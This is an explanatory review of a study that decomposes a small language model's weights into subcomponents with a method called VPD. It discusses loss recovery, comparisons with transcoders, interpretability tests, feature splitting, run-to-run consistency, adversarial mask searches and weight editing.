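Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of a language model except its token embeddings. They had trained the model on about 52 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and they trained the decomposition on about 13 billion. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents for the 24 matrices. At the end, 9,972 were live, meaning that each had an average causal importance above one in a million.

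| Layer | Live subcomponents | Important at an average position | Share of live ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The second layer has far fewer live subcomponents than the others. Its subcomponents also interact unusually strongly, so the low count may be due to a poor decomposition as much as to the layer being simple.

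In the attention layers, the subcomponents don't correspond to individual heads. Every query and key subcomponent in the second layer has weights in several heads. The pair that directs attention to recent tokens affects all the heads that attend to them, so a researcher who studied one head at a time would see only part of the mechanism. Dictionary methods have had difficulty with computations that attention layers spread over several heads.

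### How much performance survives

To test whether the important subcomponents are enough, Bushnaq and colleagues masked the others in various ways and measured the prediction loss. The table leaves out the Δ-component, except in the first row:

| What remains | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
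| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every subcomponent, multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

For each loss, the last column gives the point in training at which the original model performed about as well. With random masks, the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 26.9 percent of its training, or around step 26,900 of 100,000. With only the important subcomponents, it does about as well as the original did at around step 11,800.

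These percentages make the damage look worse than the losses do. Training improves a model quickly at first and then ever more slowly, so a loss increase of 0.01 undoes the last 18 percent of training. The original model gives the correct next token an average probability of about 6.7 percent (geometric mean), which falls to 5.8 percent with random masks and 5.3 percent with only the important subcomponents. The decomposed model still writes similar text in most of the examples that Bushnaq and colleagues show, but it has lost some of what the original learned late in training.

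Random masks do less damage than removing all the unimportant subcomponents because the masks leave those subcomponents at half strength on average. So the subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant contribute something together, even if each contributes very little.

Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other result to compare with the last column. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reported 10 percent for an autoencoder with 16 million latents that replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers 8 to 27 percent while decomposing all the layers. This is at most weak evidence that VPD does better, because GPT-4 is a vastly larger model and, as Bushnaq and colleagues note, the percentage depends on how much each model was still improving when its training ended.

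### Comparison with transcoders

For a fairer comparison, Bart Bussmann, a co-author from the research programme MATS, trained transcoders on the same model, some for single layers and some that write across layers. He replaced all four blocks of neurons with transcoders at once and measured how much the loss rose. He left the attention layers unchanged, since transcoders don't cover them.

Counting active parts fairly is difficult because the parts differ in size. A transcoder latent for one layer reads from 768 numbers and writes to 768. A subcomponent in a block of neurons has 3,840 numbers, and each block has two matrices. A cross-layer latent has between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on how many later layers it can write to. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways: the active parts per module (one matrix for VPD, one layer's dictionary for transcoders), the active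 parts behind each block's output, and the total number of active parameters. The table shows what 16 active parts per module come to, leaving out biases:

| Method | Parts per module | Parts behind each block's output | Active parameters per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 16 | 16 | 24,576 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 16 | 40 on average | 43,008 on average |
| VPD | 16 | 32 | 122,880 |

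At any given level of sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder. This was true by all three counts, including the third, which is the least favorable to VPD.

However, the methods had trained for different goals. VPD learns to preserve the model's final output, which is close to what this test measures, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce the activations at each layer. Bussmann therefore also trained transcoders to preserve the final output. This requires a choice about what each transcoder receives as input. It can receive the activations from the original model ("clean inputs"), or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders ("inherited errors"). One can also replace only one block at a time. He tested every version in all three ways, and these are the resulting increases in loss:

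| Method | Training | Same condition in the test | Different condition in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | inherited errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Per-layer transcoder | clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with inherited errors |
| Per-layer transcoder | one block at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four blocks |
| VPD | its usual losses | – | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three tests |

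VPD has no general advantage over transcoders. With clean inputs and 16 active latents per layer, for example, the transcoders raised the loss by only 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders did badly whenever the test differed from their training, and cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. Suppose the first transcoder writes 0.8 where the original block writes 1. A second transcoder that always receives this output can learn to add the missing 0.2. If it then receives the original block's output instead, it still adds 0.2, and the total is too high. The final output is right in the matched test even though the second transcoder isn't doing what the second block does. A VPD subcomponent has less opportunity to learn this kind of compensation because training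 keeps changing which matrices are masked and by how much.

This is a good argument that low loss in a matched test isn't enough, but VPD's own figures are puzzling. Replacing one block should do less damage than replacing four, yet the loss rose by about as much. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the important subcomponents in all 24 matrices, the loss rose by 0.23. That is less than in any of these tests, even though they leave the attention layers alone. The measurements may have used different data or settings. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the stability of VPD's results is more convincing than their exact size.

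The transcoders also trained on 500 million tokens, about one twenty-sixth as many as VPD, and VPD used a very large importance predictor. A transcoder may need less training, so this doesn't show that the comparison was unfair. But the results compare the methods as Bushnaq and colleagues ran them, not with equal resources.

### Can people interpret the pieces?

Many subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text. In the second attention layer, one value subcomponent is active on "and", "or", "but" and "&". Another responds to words about time and place, such as "December" and "South". A key subcomponent responds to the word "it", and an output subcomponent responds to the titles and introductions of texts, particularly scientific papers.

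We can't tell from hand-picked examples how typical this is, so Oliver Clive-Griffin of Goodfire, another co-author, ran a test called intruder detection. A language model receives several texts that activate the same subcomponent or latent, plus one that doesn't, and must pick out the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The task should be easier when the activating texts have more in common.

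VPD's score depended heavily on what counted as active. When a causal importance of 0.1 or less counted as inactive, the score rose sharply. It then roughly matched the score of transcoders trained in the usual way and beat that of transcoders trained on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the threshold by pointing out that dropping these weak cases barely raises the loss.

That seems reasonable, but the result then applies only to the stronger uses, while the average of 205 important subcomponents per position also includes the weak ones. Explaining everything in that count would require explaining the cases that lower the interpretability score as well.

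Intruder detection also measures only whether the activating texts resemble one another, not whether anyone understands what the subcomponent does to the output. Automatic labels have a similar weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write short labels for 10,000 subcomponents from samples of the text around the places where each was active. The labels seem to omit that two query subcomponents tend to be active just after the first token of a text, perhaps because Gemini based its labels on shared meaning rather than shared position.

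### Does extra capacity lead to splitting?

VPD should resist feature splitting because its unimportant subcomponents have to be removable in any combination. To test this, Bussmann ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, from about 19,000 to 156,000. In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 were live. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same, so VPD seems to have left the extra capacity unused.

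Transcoders behaved very differently. When Bussmann increased their dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of live latents grew almost as fast.

The count of 6,500 to 7,000 includes the original decomposition, which had 9,972 live subcomponents by the earlier measure. That measure required an average importance above one in a million, whereas this one requires a subcomponent to be active at least once per million tokens. Since importance never exceeds 1, any subcomponent that met the earlier standard should also meet this one if every importance above zero counts as active. The new count is lower, so it probably ignores weak activations or leaves out some matrices. The four runs can still be compared because they all used the same measure.

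More live latents could also mean that a larger dictionary had found new features. Bussmann checked this by comparing the directions that the parts write to, counting two parts as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer dictionary, 57 percent of the latents had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that many had split. For VPD, only 2.7 percent of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest.

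This second result is less impressive than it looks, because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run at all. Lee Sharkey compared five runs of each method that differed only in their random starting point. He used mean max cosine similarity, the same measure as in the toy-network tests:

| What was compared | Average cosine of the best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on activations | 0.81 |
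| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on activations | 0.61 |
| VPD, directions that subcomponents read from | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions that subcomponents write to | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |

A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. VPD's directions match much more closely than subcomponents do before training, when the cosine is 0.13, but much less closely than those in the pentagon network, which match almost perfectly. If the best match between two runs is typically around 0.5, few subcomponents will have two matches above 0.5, whether or not they have split. The stable number of live subcomponents is therefore better evidence against splitting.

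One might expect different runs to agree if they were finding the network's true mechanisms, so the low consistency raises the question of whether they are. Transcoders trained on activations agree much more, perhaps because their target specifies what each layer must produce, leaving less room for alternatives. But two runs can also agree on parts that the network doesn't use.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give this result. They think a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms. That would explain why the runs differ, but so would training that gets stuck before it reaches the best decomposition. One could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the runs lead to the same predictions about the effects of editing the model.

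### Searching for harmful masks

The least reassuring results come from VPD's own adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues let it search for the most damaging mask settings it could share across 128 texts:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks give a divergence of about 0.24, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives 67.2. At a divergence of 0.83, tokens to which the original model gives high probability get a little under half that probability on average, and the text the model writes still makes some sense. After 320 steps, the masks leave the model almost unable to predict text.

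So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents have large effects. The results with random masks show that a researcher would be unlikely to find one of these combinations by chance. But the adversary found masks that work on many texts at once, and sharing masks is meant to expose this kind of systematic fault. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect a decomposition to survive every search, for the reasons discussed earlier, but they think much greater robustness is possible. They call their current search method "relatively primitive".

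Training with the adversary helps. An otherwise identical decomposition trained without it had a much higher loss when the masks removed nearly all of the unimportant subcomponents. Random masks almost never test this case, because they keep the thousands of unimportant subcomponents at about half strength on average.

### Editing, and checks by other people

If a subcomponent performs a specific job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and Clive-Griffin tested this on a subcomponent that helps the model predict emoticons. They kept the direction it reads from and changed the direction it writes to, so that it would favour the letter "o". The edit made "o" more likely where the subcomponent was active, but also had some effects elsewhere.

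Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way of fine-tuning a model by training a small low-rank change to its weights. The hand-made edit performed worse. They also say they picked this example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. They see the method as most promising where good training examples are hard to get, or where someone wants to understand the change they are making.

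All these tests of VPD come from the team that developed it, and independent evidence appears to be scarce so far. In one outside test, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai used VPD's losses in their own method, with mixed or negative effects, but they were training a different kind of decomposition.

A hackathon project, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, uses the same 67-million-parameter model and subcomponents. Its author fine-tuned the model through selected subcomponents and found that performance improved immediately after narrowing the selection to the only one whose label mentioned German exclusively. The author describes this as an exploratory case study and "something of a sanity check". The result suggests that at least one label was accurate enough to guide a useful edit. Because the project didn't train a new decomposition, it doesn't show whether another team would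 find the same subcomponents, or whether VPD works as well on another model.
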